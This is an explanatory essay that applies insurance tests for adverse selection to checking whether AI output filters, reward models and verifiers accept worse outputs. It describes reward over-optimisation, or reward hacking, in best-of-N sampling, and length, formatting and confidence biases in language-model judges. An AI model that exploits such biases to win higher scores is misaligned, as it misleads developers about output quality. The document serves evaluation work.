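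An insurer can be pleased to find no correlation, because it suggests that customers aren't exploiting private information. But an output filter is useless if acceptance and defects are uncorrelated. A sound filter should produce a clearly negative correlation between the two.

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 easy prompts and 1,000 hard ones, and labellers grade every answer.

| Prompts | Accepted | Good among accepted | Rejected | Good among rejected |
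|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 190 (95%) | 800 | 680 (85%) |
| Hard | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 590 (59%) | 1,000 | 740 (74%) |

Accepted answers are better than rejected ones by 10 points on easy prompts and by 20 on hard ones, but worse by 15 points overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because 80% of accepted answers come from hard prompts, compared with 20% of rejected ones. A filter might produce this pattern if it accepts answers that are too difficult for it to assess. More labels wouldn't remove the reversal, because the 95% interval for the overall difference is already −19 to −11 points.

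We can compare like with like by giving both groups the same mix of prompts. If half the prompts were easy and half were hard, accepted quality would be (95% + 50%)/2 = 72.5% and rejected quality would be (85% + 30%)/2 = 57.5%. The difference is now 15 points in the filter's favour.

Both comparisons are correct, and which one matters depends on what happens after a rejection. Some pipelines discard rejected answers, for example when collecting training data. The filter does harm there, because only 59% of the remaining answers are good, compared with 66.5% of all answers. Other pipelines draw new answers to the same prompt until the filter accepts one, and in that case the filter helps. If all prompts of the same type are alike, 95% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones end with a good answer, or 72.5% overall.

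The remedy differs too. In the pipeline that discards answers, the filter already ranks answers usefully within each type, so the developer could loosen its threshold for easy prompts and tighten it for hard ones without training a new filter.

The opposite reversal is easier to miss because the overall figures look good. Suppose the filter accepts 800 of 1,000 answers to easy prompts, and 88% of those are good, compared with 95% of the ones it rejects. On hard prompts it accepts 200 of 1,000, and 35% of those are good, compared with 45% of the rejected ones. Overall, 77% of accepted answers are good, compared with 55% of rejected ones, because the filter mostly accepts answers to easy prompts. But on both types of prompt, it accepts worse answers than it rejects. In a pipeline that redraws rejected answers, it would lower the share of prompts with a good answer from 66% to 61.5%.

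### Many controls at once

With two or three types of prompt, a tester can compare accepted and rejected outputs within each type and average the differences, weighting each type by its share of traffic. The separate differences are also worth reporting, because they can cancel out in the average. For example, if half the outputs are code and half are prose, a filter whose accepted code scores 10 points lower than its rejected code, and whose accepted prose scores 10 points higher than its rejected prose, would have an average difference of zero.

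With many prompt features, the cells become too small, and the method that Maliar and Salanié used for the covariance is more practical:

1. Train one model to predict from the prompt features whether the filter will accept an output, and another to predict whether the output will have a defect.
2. Apply both models to outputs that they did not train on.
3. For each output, subtract the predicted probability of acceptance from 1 if the filter accepted it and from 0 if not. Do the same for defects.
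4. Multiply the two residuals and average the products over all outputs. A positive average means that the filter tends to accept the worse outputs among similar prompts.

In the first example, the filter accepts 20% of answers to easy prompts, and 13% of all answers to easy prompts have defects. An accepted answer with a defect contributes (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.13) = 0.70, and a rejected answer with a defect contributes (0 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.13) = −0.17. The average product is −0.016 for easy prompts, −0.032 for hard ones and −0.024 overall, so the filter is accepting the better answers.

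The method tolerates imperfect models because the bias at any output is the product of the errors in the two predictions, so an error in one matters only where the other is also wrong. For example, if both predictions are 5 percentage points too high, the average product rises by only 0.0025.

Leaving out an important feature makes both errors large. If the models ignore difficulty, they predict a 50% chance of acceptance and a 33.5% chance of a defect for every output. These predictions are too high by 0.30 and 0.205 for easy prompts, and too low by the same amounts for hard prompts. The product of the errors is 0.0615 for both. Adding this to the true −0.024 gives +0.0375, so the filter appears to choose the worse answers.

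The models also have to allow for non-linear effects of the features. According to Cohen and Siegelman, Puelz and Snow reported adverse selection in car insurance in 1994, but Dionne, Gouriéroux and Vanasse criticised them for ignoring such effects. Once those three allowed for non-linear effects in similar data from another insurer, they found no adverse selection. A tester who assumes that acceptance rises or falls steadily with difficulty could make the same mistake. Sorting prompts into several bands of difficulty is safer than fitting a single straight line or splitting them only into easy and hard.

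### How a probit can mislead

An alternative is a bivariate probit, which reduces the test to one number, ρ, and so seems convenient. But ρ can have the wrong sign if the model is wrong, as Komarova and Matcham (2026) show in *The Anatomy of Dependence in Multivariate Ordered Choice*.

The standard model gives each outcome a cut-off on a hidden scale and assumes that the cut-off for one outcome doesn't depend on the other outcome. That assumption may fail in health insurance. An insured person may see a doctor about a complaint that an uninsured person would ignore, so insurance lowers the cut-off for using care. The standard model has no separate term for this effect, so the estimate of ρ includes it.

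Komarova and Matcham simulated 250 samples of 5,000 people in which one outcome moved the cut-off for the other. The true correlation between the hidden influences was 0.33, but the standard model's average estimate was between −0.93 and −0.97, depending on how they generated the control variable. They then analysed insurance and medical spending for about 60,000 Americans, and the standard model estimated the same correlation at 0.21. When they let the cut-offs for spending depend on insurance, the estimate fell to 0.04, and they concluded that most of the link between insurance and spending was moral hazard.

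The simulation is an extreme case, since the cut-off moved by 3.5 standard deviations. The standard model correctly found that the two simulated outcomes were negatively related, as a comparison within groups would have, but it misestimated the relationship between the hidden influences. Komarova and Matcham's estimate of that relationship for American health insurance also assumes a normal distribution.

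Someone testing a filter usually wants to know whether accepted outputs are worse than rejected ones, and doesn't need to estimate hidden influences. Reporting differences in quality within types of prompt, or the average product of residuals, is therefore better than relying on the sign of ρ.

### Which controls belong in the test

In insurance, the rule is to control for everything the insurer uses to set prices. Leaving something out or controlling too crudely can create a false correlation, while adding information the insurer lacks can hide a real one. Cohen and Siegelman describe a 1999 study by Richaudeau, who had data on how far French drivers travelled each year, which their insurers didn't know. The link between cover and accidents was not significant when distance was among the controls, but came close to significance when it was left out. People who drove more apparently bought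 more cover, and controlling for distance removed the evidence of this.

The rule has to be adapted for filters. A filter reads the whole output, and identical answers to the same prompt normally get the same verdict and have the same quality. If the tester controlled for everything the filter reads, there would be nothing left to compare. The closest counterpart to the insurer's price categories is what the developer knows before the generator writes anything. This includes the type of task, its language and difficulty, the length the user asked for, and any rule that sets a stricter threshold for some prompts, such as medical ones.

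The main test should usually not control for features of the output itself, because they may be the reason the filter goes wrong. Suppose that, of 1,000 answers to similar prompts, 500 are long and 500 are short. 60% of the long answers are good, as are 80% of the short ones. The filter accepts 90% of the long answers and 10% of the short ones, regardless of quality. Overall, 62% of accepted answers are good, compared with 78% of rejected ones, so the filter is adverse. A tester who controls for length will find no difference and conclude that the filter is merely useless.

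The same applies to confident wording, formatting and the number of citations. The filter's own score is the worst control, because if the filter applies a fixed threshold, all outputs with the same score get the same verdict, and accepted outputs can't be compared with rejected ones at that score.

Difficulty needs to be measured independently of the filter, for example by a benchmark's published difficulty rating or the share of correct answers in an earlier batch. A rating from the filter, or from a model like it, could carry the filter's mistakes into the controls. Anything that happens after the decision, such as whether users edited the answer, is also unsuitable because it may result from acceptance.

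Which features to control for depends on the purpose of the test. If a pipeline takes answers from several generators, controlling for the generator shows whether the filter picks the better answers from each one. But it also hides any tendency to favour the weakest generator, which matters if the filter decides whose answers reach users. Running the test with and without that control separates the two problems.

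AI developers, unlike insurers, can draw several outputs for the same prompt and compare the accepted ones with the rejected ones. This controls for every feature of the prompt, including those nobody has measured. Suppose labellers grade eight answers to one prompt. The filter accepted five, of which three are good, and rejected three, of which two are good. The share of good answers among those accepted minus the share among those rejected is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. The tester averages these differences over many prompts and calculates the standard error from how much they vary between prompts. Best-of-N already produces suitable data, with one accepted answer and N − 1 rejected ones for every prompt.

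Prompts on which the filter accepts or rejects all eight answers contribute nothing, so the result describes only the prompts with mixed verdicts. If the filter accepts 60% of answers on every prompt, about 98% of prompts will have mixed verdicts. If it accepts 99%, only about 8% will, and the tester will need roughly 13 prompts to find each usable one.

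## Finding attributes that predict both acceptance and defects

Comparing outputs for similar prompts can still miss a fault in a filter. If one feature of the filter lets in worse outputs and another lets in better ones, the two effects can cancel out, leaving accepted and rejected outputs equally good on average. Economists studying insurance ran into the same problem and developed a way to test for the separate effects instead of their sum.

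### Two forces that cancel

In *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, Finkelstein and McGarry (2006) studied American long-term care insurance, which pays for care at home or in a nursing home. They followed about 5,000 people, whose average age was 78, from 1995 to 2000. At the start, 11% had the insurance. Over the next five years, 16% entered a nursing home. A survey had asked them to rate their chance of entering one within five years from 0 to 100. Finkelstein and McGarry also used the industry's actuarial model to work out what insurers would have predicted for each person, to compare people whom insurers would treat alike.

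Among people with the same actuarial prediction, those with insurance were 2 percentage points less likely to enter a nursing home, with a margin of error of 3 points. The positive correlation test therefore gave no evidence that customers knew more than insurers. Other comparisons from the same survey, also among people with the same prediction, showed that customers did know more.

| Comparison | Difference in having insurance | Difference in entering a nursing home |
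|---|---|---|
| Own estimate of the risk 10 points higher | +1.0 points | +0.4 points |
| Richest quarter instead of poorest | +13.1 | −3.8 |
| All recommended health checks instead of none | +5.2 | −5.4 |
| Always wears a seat belt | +4.8 | −3.1 |

People who expected to need care bought more insurance and later used more care, which is adverse selection. Rich people and cautious people also bought more insurance but used less care, which is advantageous selection. The rich have more reason to buy insurance because they have more savings to lose. Medicaid, the public programme for the poor, covers long-term care only after people have spent nearly all their savings.

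The evidence for advantageous selection is the weaker of the two. When Finkelstein and McGarry controlled for everything on insurers' application forms, including more than 35 health indicators, the last three differences in nursing-home use shrank to less than 2 points and were no longer significant. But insurers probably don't use all those details to set prices, so these controls may be too strict.

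### An attribute the insurer ignores

Finkelstein and Poterba (2006), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information Using 'Unused Observables' in Insurance Markets*, apply the same idea without asking people about their own risk. They look for an "unused observable", a characteristic that someone can observe but the insurer doesn't use to set prices. The test takes the correlation test's equations for cover and claims, where X is the information the insurer uses to set prices, and adds this characteristic as W:

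cover = Xβ + aW + ε

claims = Xγ + dW + μ

If a and d both differ from zero, W predicts both how much cover people buy and how much they claim, so the insurer's prices leave out a relevant factor. Selection is adverse if a and d have the same sign and advantageous if they have opposite signs.

Finkelstein and Poterba tested 52,824 annuities from a large British insurer. The expensive annuity customers are those who live longest. The insurer set prices by age and sex, and recorded postcodes but didn't use them in pricing. Finkelstein and Poterba matched each postcode to census figures for its ward, a district of about 9,000 people, and used the share of adults with qualifications above A-level, the British school-leaving exam.

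People in better-educated wards lived longer. A man who bought an annuity at 65 in 1994 and was still alive in 1998 had a 10.7% chance of dying in the next five years if he lived in an average ward. The chance was 9.7% in a ward where the share of qualified adults was one standard deviation (about 8 percentage points) higher. For women, the figures were 4.3% and 3.7%.

People in better-educated wards also bought larger annuities. The same 8-point difference was associated with an initial payment about 14% to 25% higher, depending on the type of policy. The paper reports this as 0.13% to 0.22%, but those figures are changes in the logarithm of the payment, not percentages. Both relationships raised the insurer's costs, so the selection was adverse.

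Postcodes explained only part of the link between annuity choice and mortality. Some annuities guarantee payments for several years even if the customer dies, which suits people who expect to die early. Buyers of these annuities died sooner, and controlling for the education level of their ward hardly changed the result. A ward average is a crude measure of a person's circumstances, since differences between wards account for only 23% of the variation in people's education.

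British insurers later began using postcodes themselves. Newspapers attacked the idea in 2003, but Legal & General adopted it in 2007, and it became standard within a few years. By 2010, a 65-year-old man in London who spent £100,000 on an annuity received an income 4.28% lower than he would have in Glasgow.

### The test for a filter

For a filter, the procedure has four steps.

1. List attributes that the filter isn't supposed to judge by, such as length, formatting, confident tone and the model that wrote the output. Many are easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) simply counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers.
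2. Regress acceptance on each attribute, controlling for the type and difficulty of the prompt. This step needs no quality labels, so it can use the whole log.
3. Label a random sample of accepted and rejected outputs, and regress defects on the same attribute with the same controls. If only the first regression controls for difficulty, long answers may seem defective just because hard prompts get longer answers.
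4. Compare the signs of the two coefficients.

| Attribute's link to acceptance | Attribute's link to defects | Effect on the filter |
|---|---|---|
| + | + | Lets in worse outputs |
| − | − | Keeps out better outputs |
| + | − | Lets in better outputs |
| − | + | Keeps out worse outputs |

The defect labels must cover rejected outputs too. Suppose 30% of long answers and 15% of short ones have defects. The filter accepts 40% of the long answers, and 5% of those accepted have defects. It accepts 80% of the short answers, and 12% of those accepted have defects. Long answers are worse overall, so the filter is right to reject more of them. But someone who labels only accepted answers would conclude that long answers are better and that the filter wrongly rejects them.

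### An example with long answers

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers to similar prompts, half of them long and half short.

| Answers | Accepted, good | Accepted, bad | Rejected, good | Rejected, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 315 | 90 | 35 | 60 |
| Short | 255 | 15 | 170 | 60 |
| All | 570 | 105 | 205 | 120 |

Overall, the filter looks fine, since 84% of accepted answers are good, compared with 63% of rejected ones. But it accepts 81% of long answers and only 54% of short ones, so a is +0.27. And 30% of long answers are bad, compared with 15% of short ones, so d is +0.15. The filter is therefore letting in worse answers by accepting long ones more often. If 300 long and 300 short answers were chosen at random and labelled, the margin of error on d would be about 0.07, small enough to detect this difference.

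The two coefficients also show how much length matters. The covariance between acceptance and defects, which is negative for a sound filter, is the sum of two parts:

a × d × V + (average covariance among answers of the same length)

V is the variance of the attribute or, with controls, the variance that the controls leave unexplained. It is 0.25 when half the answers are long, so length contributes 0.27 × 0.15 × 0.25 = +0.010. Among answers of the same length, the covariance is −0.057, so the total is −0.047. Length cancels nearly a fifth of the filter's useful selection. If the developer removed the link between length and acceptance, and everything else stayed the same, accepted quality would rise from 84.4% to 85.9%.

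With the same fault, a weaker filter could seem useless even though it could tell good answers from bad ones of the same length. If the covariance among answers of the same length were only −0.010, the total covariance would be about zero, and accepted and rejected answers would be about equally good on average.

### Length and style biases in reward models and judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five language-model judges pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In one set, the answers had the same content, but one used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. In another, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one.

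| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This suggests that easier reading does not fully explain these judges' preference for formatting.

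Reward models have similar biases, though not always in the expected direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics questions, pairing a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct one of about 170 or 480 words. An older model usually chose the correct answer when it was long but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer models, which developers had trained not to favour length, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long.

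A simple correlation can hide this. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of those newer models, gave higher scores to longer answers on a general benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.27), perhaps because the longer answers were often better.

All five models also favoured confident wording. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The writing style of particular language models mattered less. Its correlation with reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and language model.

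These experiments measure only the link between an attribute and acceptance. Whether a bias lets in worse outputs also depends on how the attribute relates to defects in the pipeline's own outputs. If a generator hedges mainly when it is wrong, a filter that favours confident answers will usually favour correct ones.

There is some evidence that longer responses contain a higher share of factual errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checked each factual statement. The share that was correct fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 words. For descriptions of other topics, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. Accuracy seemed to fall mainly because the model ran out of facts it could state reliably.

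How serious this is depends on how defects are measured. If a biography five times as long contains five times as many statements, the number of false ones rises more than eightfold. Length therefore strongly predicts the number of false statements, but only weakly predicts the share of statements that are false. Longer answers may also be more complete, and neither measure includes completeness.

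These results make it plausible that a filter built on Llama 3.3 or Gemini 2.5 would accept less accurate biographies because they are longer. But none of these studies measured how length relates to both acceptance and accuracy on the same outputs. A tester who does so should not label defects with a judge that favours length.

### Trying many attributes

A tester can easily list dozens of attributes, and a language model can suggest more, but some will seem to matter by chance. The acceptance regression can use the whole log, so it may find small but real links for nearly every attribute. In that case, only the defect regression, which relies on a few hundred labels, can rule out false findings. If none of 40 attributes is related to defects, about two will still be statistically significant at the 5% level, and on average one of them will have the sign that suggests a fault.

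One remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. For each attribute, the tester takes the larger of the two p-values, because the attribute must predict both acceptance and defects. The tester then sorts the 40 resulting p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a limit of 0.05 × k/40. The last attribute whose p-value is below its limit passes, as do all those before it. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.03 and 0.04, their limits are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375 and 0.005, so only the first two attributes pass, provided no later p-value is below its limit.

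The tester should also set aside some of the labels and use them only to confirm the attributes that pass the first stage. The estimates from these labels will usually be smaller, because attributes whose first estimates were too high by chance are more likely to pass.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both steps for text classifiers. A language model suggests patterns and writes a small program for each one that checks whether a text contains it. The system tests the patterns on one part of the data and retests the significant ones on another. It then edits texts to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. In a dataset of sentence pairs, the system confirmed ten patterns that predicted the correct label. The classifier BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa relied on six.

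Developers can run the same editing test on a filter by shortening some long answers without changing their content and resubmitting them. If acceptance falls, the filter is responding to length itself. If it doesn't, the filter may be responding to something that often accompanies length, such as extra examples. The filter still accepts long answers more often in that case, but penalising length would be the wrong fix.

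### From a finding to a repair

Finding an attribute that predicts acceptance and defects in the same direction reveals a fault, but it doesn't show whether the filter does harm overall, because other attributes may offset it. In long-term care insurance, for example, people with more children were less likely to have insurance and less likely to need care, which is adverse selection, but wealth and caution predicted insurance and need for care in opposite directions. Measuring the filter's total effect still requires comparing the quality of accepted and rejected outputs. Failing to find a fault this way doesn't show that the filter has none, because the tester may not have measured the attribute that matters.

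A clear fault in a filter may also have little effect on the quality of the outputs it accepts. Fein and colleagues used reward models to choose among 64 answers to each mathematics question. Among answers to the same question, the absolute correlation between length and reward averaged 0.076. Removing the part of each model's internal signal that tracked length cut the correlation to 0.007, but raised the accuracy of the chosen answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

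Developers can also do what the annuity insurers did and add the attribute to the rule, for instance by setting a higher threshold for long answers. But fixing one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

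Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere. They recommend checking length, confidence, flattery and correctness together, on outputs selected by the corrected reward or produced by a model trained on it. A developer who repairs a filter should therefore retest all the original attributes on new outputs, and again compare the quality of accepted and rejected outputs.

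## Moving the threshold to see the quality of marginal outputs

Comparing accepted with rejected outputs tests a filter only at its current threshold, and the result can reverse at a different one. Suppose a filter scores 1,000 outputs and labellers grade all of them.

| Outputs, by score | Number | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Next | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Lowest | 500 | 240 (48%) |

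If the filter accepts the top 500 outputs, 72% of accepted outputs are good, compared with 48% of rejected ones, so it looks sound. If it accepts only the top 100, 40% of accepted outputs are good, compared with 62% of rejected ones, so it is adverse. The scores are the same in both cases, but at the looser threshold, the 400 outputs ranked 101 to 500 raise the average enough to hide the poor ones at the top.

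A developer who tested this filter at the looser threshold and then tightened it to improve the outputs would get much worse ones. To predict the effect of such a change, the developer needs to know the quality of the marginal outputs, the ones the change would move from accepted to rejected.

### The cost-curve test

Adverse selection in insurance also depends on the marginal customers, those who would drop out if the price rose. An insurer's records don't show who these customers are, which Einav and Finkelstein give as the reason early tests compared averages instead. The cost-curve test, which Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen introduced in 2010, finds the marginal customers by changing the price.

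Suppose 1,000 people buy a policy at $1,000 a year and cost the insurer $900 each on average. At $1,100, 900 of them buy it, and their average cost is $930. The total cost falls from $900,000 to $837,000, so the 100 people who left had cost $63,000, or $630 each. They cost less to insure than the people who stayed, so selection is adverse. If the average cost had fallen when the price rose, selection would have been advantageous.

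With many prices, the analyst fits a line to the people who bought the policy:

cost = γ + δ × price + error

A positive δ indicates adverse selection, and a negative δ indicates advantageous selection. The test deliberately restricts the sample to people whose behaviour the price has influenced. Analysts normally avoid this, but here the aim is to measure how the group of buyers changes.

The price has to change for reasons unrelated to the customers' health. If an insurer raises its price because its customers have become sicker, price and cost will rise together even if nobody leaves.

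Unlike the correlation test, the cost-curve test separates selection from moral hazard. Everyone in the sample has the same policy, and so the same reason to be careless or to see a doctor more often. Finkelstein mentions the complication that some people may buy insurance because they expect to use more care once they have it. Einav and Finkelstein count this as selection too.

### Premiums on either side of a boundary

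Panhans (2019), in *Adverse Selection in ACA Exchange Markets*, applied the idea to Colorado's health insurance exchange, a marketplace created by the Affordable Care Act. From 2014, insurers there set premiums by multiplying a plan's base rate by one factor for the customer's age and another for their "rating area". So people on opposite sides of an area boundary could pay different premiums while using the same hospitals.

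Panhans matched neighbouring zip codes across these boundaries into 32 pairs. For one standard plan, the premium gap within a pair ranged from about 1% to over 40%, with a median of 15%. Panhans then compared the medical spending of insured people within each pair. An extra $1 on the monthly premium raised their average annual spending by $0.85 to $0.95 in 2014, so selection was adverse. The effect was weaker in 2015.

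An extra $1 a month in premiums brings in $12 a year per customer, so by this estimate the worse mix of customers used up only 7% to 8% of the extra revenue. A version in logarithms seems to show a much stronger effect, with a 1% higher premium raising spending by about 0.8%. The two estimates can differ this much because logarithms give a lot of weight to the difference between spending nothing and spending a little.

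Some rating areas might have had higher premiums because their residents were sicker, so the comparison uses only close neighbours in the same hospital market. Panhans also ran the same comparison on spending in 2013, before the new premiums applied, and the results supported the design. If anything, the main estimate may be too low, because Panhans's appendix derives it as a lower bound on selection into having insurance at all.

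### Randomising a filter's threshold

AI developers don't need to look for boundaries, because they can set the threshold at random:

1. Choose a strict and a lenient threshold on either side of the current one. The outputs that score between them form the band under test.
2. Assign each prompt to one of the two thresholds at random. If the pipeline redraws rejected outputs, keep the same threshold for every attempt.
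3. Record the acceptance rate under each threshold, and label a random sample of the accepted outputs.
4. Calculate the quality of the outputs that only the lenient threshold accepts.

If α and p are the acceptance rate and accepted quality, and L and S stand for lenient and strict, the quality of these marginal outputs is

m = (α_L × p_L − α_S × p_S) / (α_L − α_S)

In the opening example, the lenient threshold might accept 50% of outputs and the strict one 10%. The middle band is the 40% that only the lenient threshold accepts, and the formula gives its quality as (0.50 × 0.72 − 0.10 × 0.40)/0.40 = 0.80. Tightening the filter would discard these outputs and keep worse ones, with a quality of 0.40.

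The formula assumes that the lenient setting accepts everything the strict one does. A score with a cut-off guarantees this. A human reviewer whose manager asks for stricter standards might start rejecting some kinds of output and accepting others they used to reject, and m would then reflect both changes.

If the pipeline stores its scores, labelling outputs directly from the band is much more efficient than the randomised comparison. With 1,000 outputs under each threshold and labels for all 600 accepted ones, that comparison estimates m with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. A random sample of 180 outputs from the band would be as precise. The advantage grows as the band narrows. If the thresholds accepted 50% and 45% of outputs, the randomised comparison would need nearly 90,000 outputs under each to match that precision.

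Random thresholds are mainly useful when direct labelling is impossible, for example because an outside supplier offers a strictness setting but no scores, or because a fault appears only when someone uses the output. In the second case, a developer who has the scores can accept each output in the band with probability one half and follow up the accepted ones. This random bypass covers only borderline outputs, so it releases far fewer bad ones than a bypass open to everything the filter rejects.

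Past changes to a threshold are a poor substitute for random ones, because operators usually make them in response to events. Suppose 70% of outputs are good on a normal day, and the filter accepts 90% of good outputs (T = 0.9) and 50% of bad ones (F = 0.5), so 81% of accepted outputs are good. On days when only 40% of outputs are good, the operator tightens the filter, which lowers T to 0.7 and F to 0.2, and 70% of accepted outputs are good. In the log, a stricter threshold therefore appears to lower the quality of accepted outputs, although on a normal day the same change would have raised it to 89%.

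### Choosing where to test

The result applies only to the band under test. Einav and Finkelstein make the same point about prices, warning that estimating the cost curve outside the range of observed prices requires assumptions. In the opening example, suppose the filter accepts the top 500 and the tester randomises between accepting 450 and accepting 550. Of the 100 outputs that switch, 64% are good, compared with 71% of the 450 above them. A filter that ranks outputs properly would produce this pattern, but the comparison doesn't show how good the top 100 are.

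Before making a large change to the threshold, a developer should label a sample of outputs from each score band between the old and new thresholds, and another sample from all outputs above the new one. A hundred labels per band give a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 40% from 80%.

Marginal quality is also the right figure for setting a threshold. If accepting a bad output does three times as much harm as accepting a good one brings benefit, a band is worth accepting only if more than 75% of its outputs are good. In the example, that means accepting the middle band and rejecting the lowest and highest. Different groups of outputs may need separate estimates, since marginal quality can differ between groups at the same threshold.

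### The ROC curve

Dorner and colleagues give a theory of how filtering works across all thresholds. For one prompt, the share of good outputs among those accepted is

p1 = Tπ / [Tπ + F(1 − π)]

Here π is the base rate, and T and F are the shares of good and bad outputs that the filter accepts. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of good outputs to bad ones, because filtering multiplies the odds by T/F. In the opening example, 600 outputs are good and 400 are bad, so the odds are 1.5. The top 100 contain 6.7% of the good outputs and 15% of the bad ones, so T/F is 0.44. The odds fall to 0.67, which corresponds to a quality of 40%.

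The ROC curve plots T against F as the threshold moves, from the bottom left, where the filter accepts nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything. A straight line from the origin to a point on the curve has slope T/F, which determines the average quality of the accepted outputs. The slope of the curve at that point determines the quality of the marginal outputs in the same way. The two slopes correspond to the average and marginal cost of insured customers.

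| Outputs, by score | Share of all good outputs | Share of all bad outputs | Slope of the curve | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 100 | 0.067 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 40% |
| Next 400 | 0.533 | 0.20 | 2.67 | 80% |
| Lowest 500 | 0.400 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 48% |

If higher scores always meant better outputs, the slope would fall steadily from left to right. The curve would then be concave, and tightening the threshold would never lower quality. Here the slope rises from 0.44 to 2.67 before it falls, so the curve isn't concave.

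As the filter becomes very strict, T and F both approach zero, and T/F approaches the curve's slope at the origin, s. Accepted quality then approaches

sπ / (sπ + 1 − π)

If half of all outputs are good and s is 9, the limit is 90%, however many outputs the filter rejects. Quality can reach 100% only if good outputs vastly outnumber bad ones at the top scores, for example because the strictest threshold still accepts some good outputs and no bad ones. The same limit may apply to training. Dorner and colleagues show that if a developer rewards a model for passing the filter, the model's best strategy approaches the distribution of accepted outputs as the penalty for departing from its original behaviour shrinks.

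### Why loose thresholds don't predict strict ones

A loose threshold rejects only the lowest-scoring outputs, so its results depend on the top right of the ROC curve, while a strict threshold's results depend on the bottom left. You can't infer much about one end of the curve from the other. Suppose a second filter has the same lowest band as the first, but its top 100 outputs are all good and 65% of the next 400 are. When either filter accepts its top 500, 72% of the accepted outputs are good, and the two filters' results can also be identical at any looser threshold. But when each accepts only its top 100, 40% of the first filter's accepted outputs are good, compared with 100% of the second's.

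Dorner and colleagues prove in general that knowing a filter's accuracy at every threshold up to some level of strictness doesn't determine its accuracy at the strictest thresholds, which could still approach either 0 or 1. If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy can't decline as the threshold tightens further, but it might stay the same or rise to 1.

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH500 (harder ones). Verifiers reasoned about each answer and then scored it from 0 to 10, usually five times, and the researchers averaged the scores. For a few individual questions, they drew 1,000 answers, estimated each verifier's ROC curve and predicted how accuracy would change with more samples. The predictions were close, but this was a check of the formulas rather than a forecast, because the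 researchers estimated the curves from the same answers they used to simulate the filtering.

On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost the same accuracy when the system chose the best of up to three answers, but their accuracies diverged when it chose from more. Over all of GSM8K, verifiers built on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally accurate with few answers per question but noticeably different with more. A developer who compared them using only a few answers per question would have seen no reason to prefer either.

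### Best-of-N as a strict threshold

Best-of-N has no fixed threshold, but it almost always picks an output that a very strict threshold would accept. The chance that the picked output is in the top share q of the generator's outputs is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With N = 64, it is in the top 1% nearly half the time.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the quality of the winner as

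V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

where u is an output's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average quality at that rank. The other factor is the probability density of the winner's rank, which shifts towards 1 as N grows. If every prompt had the mix of outputs in the opening example, the results would be:

| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
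|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good winners | 60.0% | 64.4% | 65.2% | 64.2% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 40.0% |

Quality peaks at N = 3. From N = 7, best-of-N is worse than picking an output at random, so it is an adverse filter. This is reward over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, where pursuing a higher score beyond some point lowers true quality.

Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of V(N) can't change direction more often than Q does, so quality can decline as N rises only if it also declines somewhere as the score rises. Dorner and colleagues reach the same conclusion for good/bad labels, where a decline requires a ROC curve that isn't concave. A decline in quality at high scores can be hard to detect when N is small. If it affects only the top 0.1% of scores, it can change the result of best-of-4 by at most 0.4 percentage points, but the result of best-of-64 by up to 6.2.

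If the ROC curve is concave, redrawing until an output passes a threshold does at least as well as best-of-N with the same average number of samples. Dorner and colleagues found that redrawing did better on both GSM8K and MATH500, though the advantage disappeared as the number of samples grew.

### Why the highest scores can go to bad outputs

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If the scores of each kind are normally distributed, moving from one sample to two helps when correct answers score higher on average, but with many samples the kind with the wider spread wins, because the highest of many draws depends more on the spread than on the average. Quality therefore rises and then falls as N grows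 if correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more.

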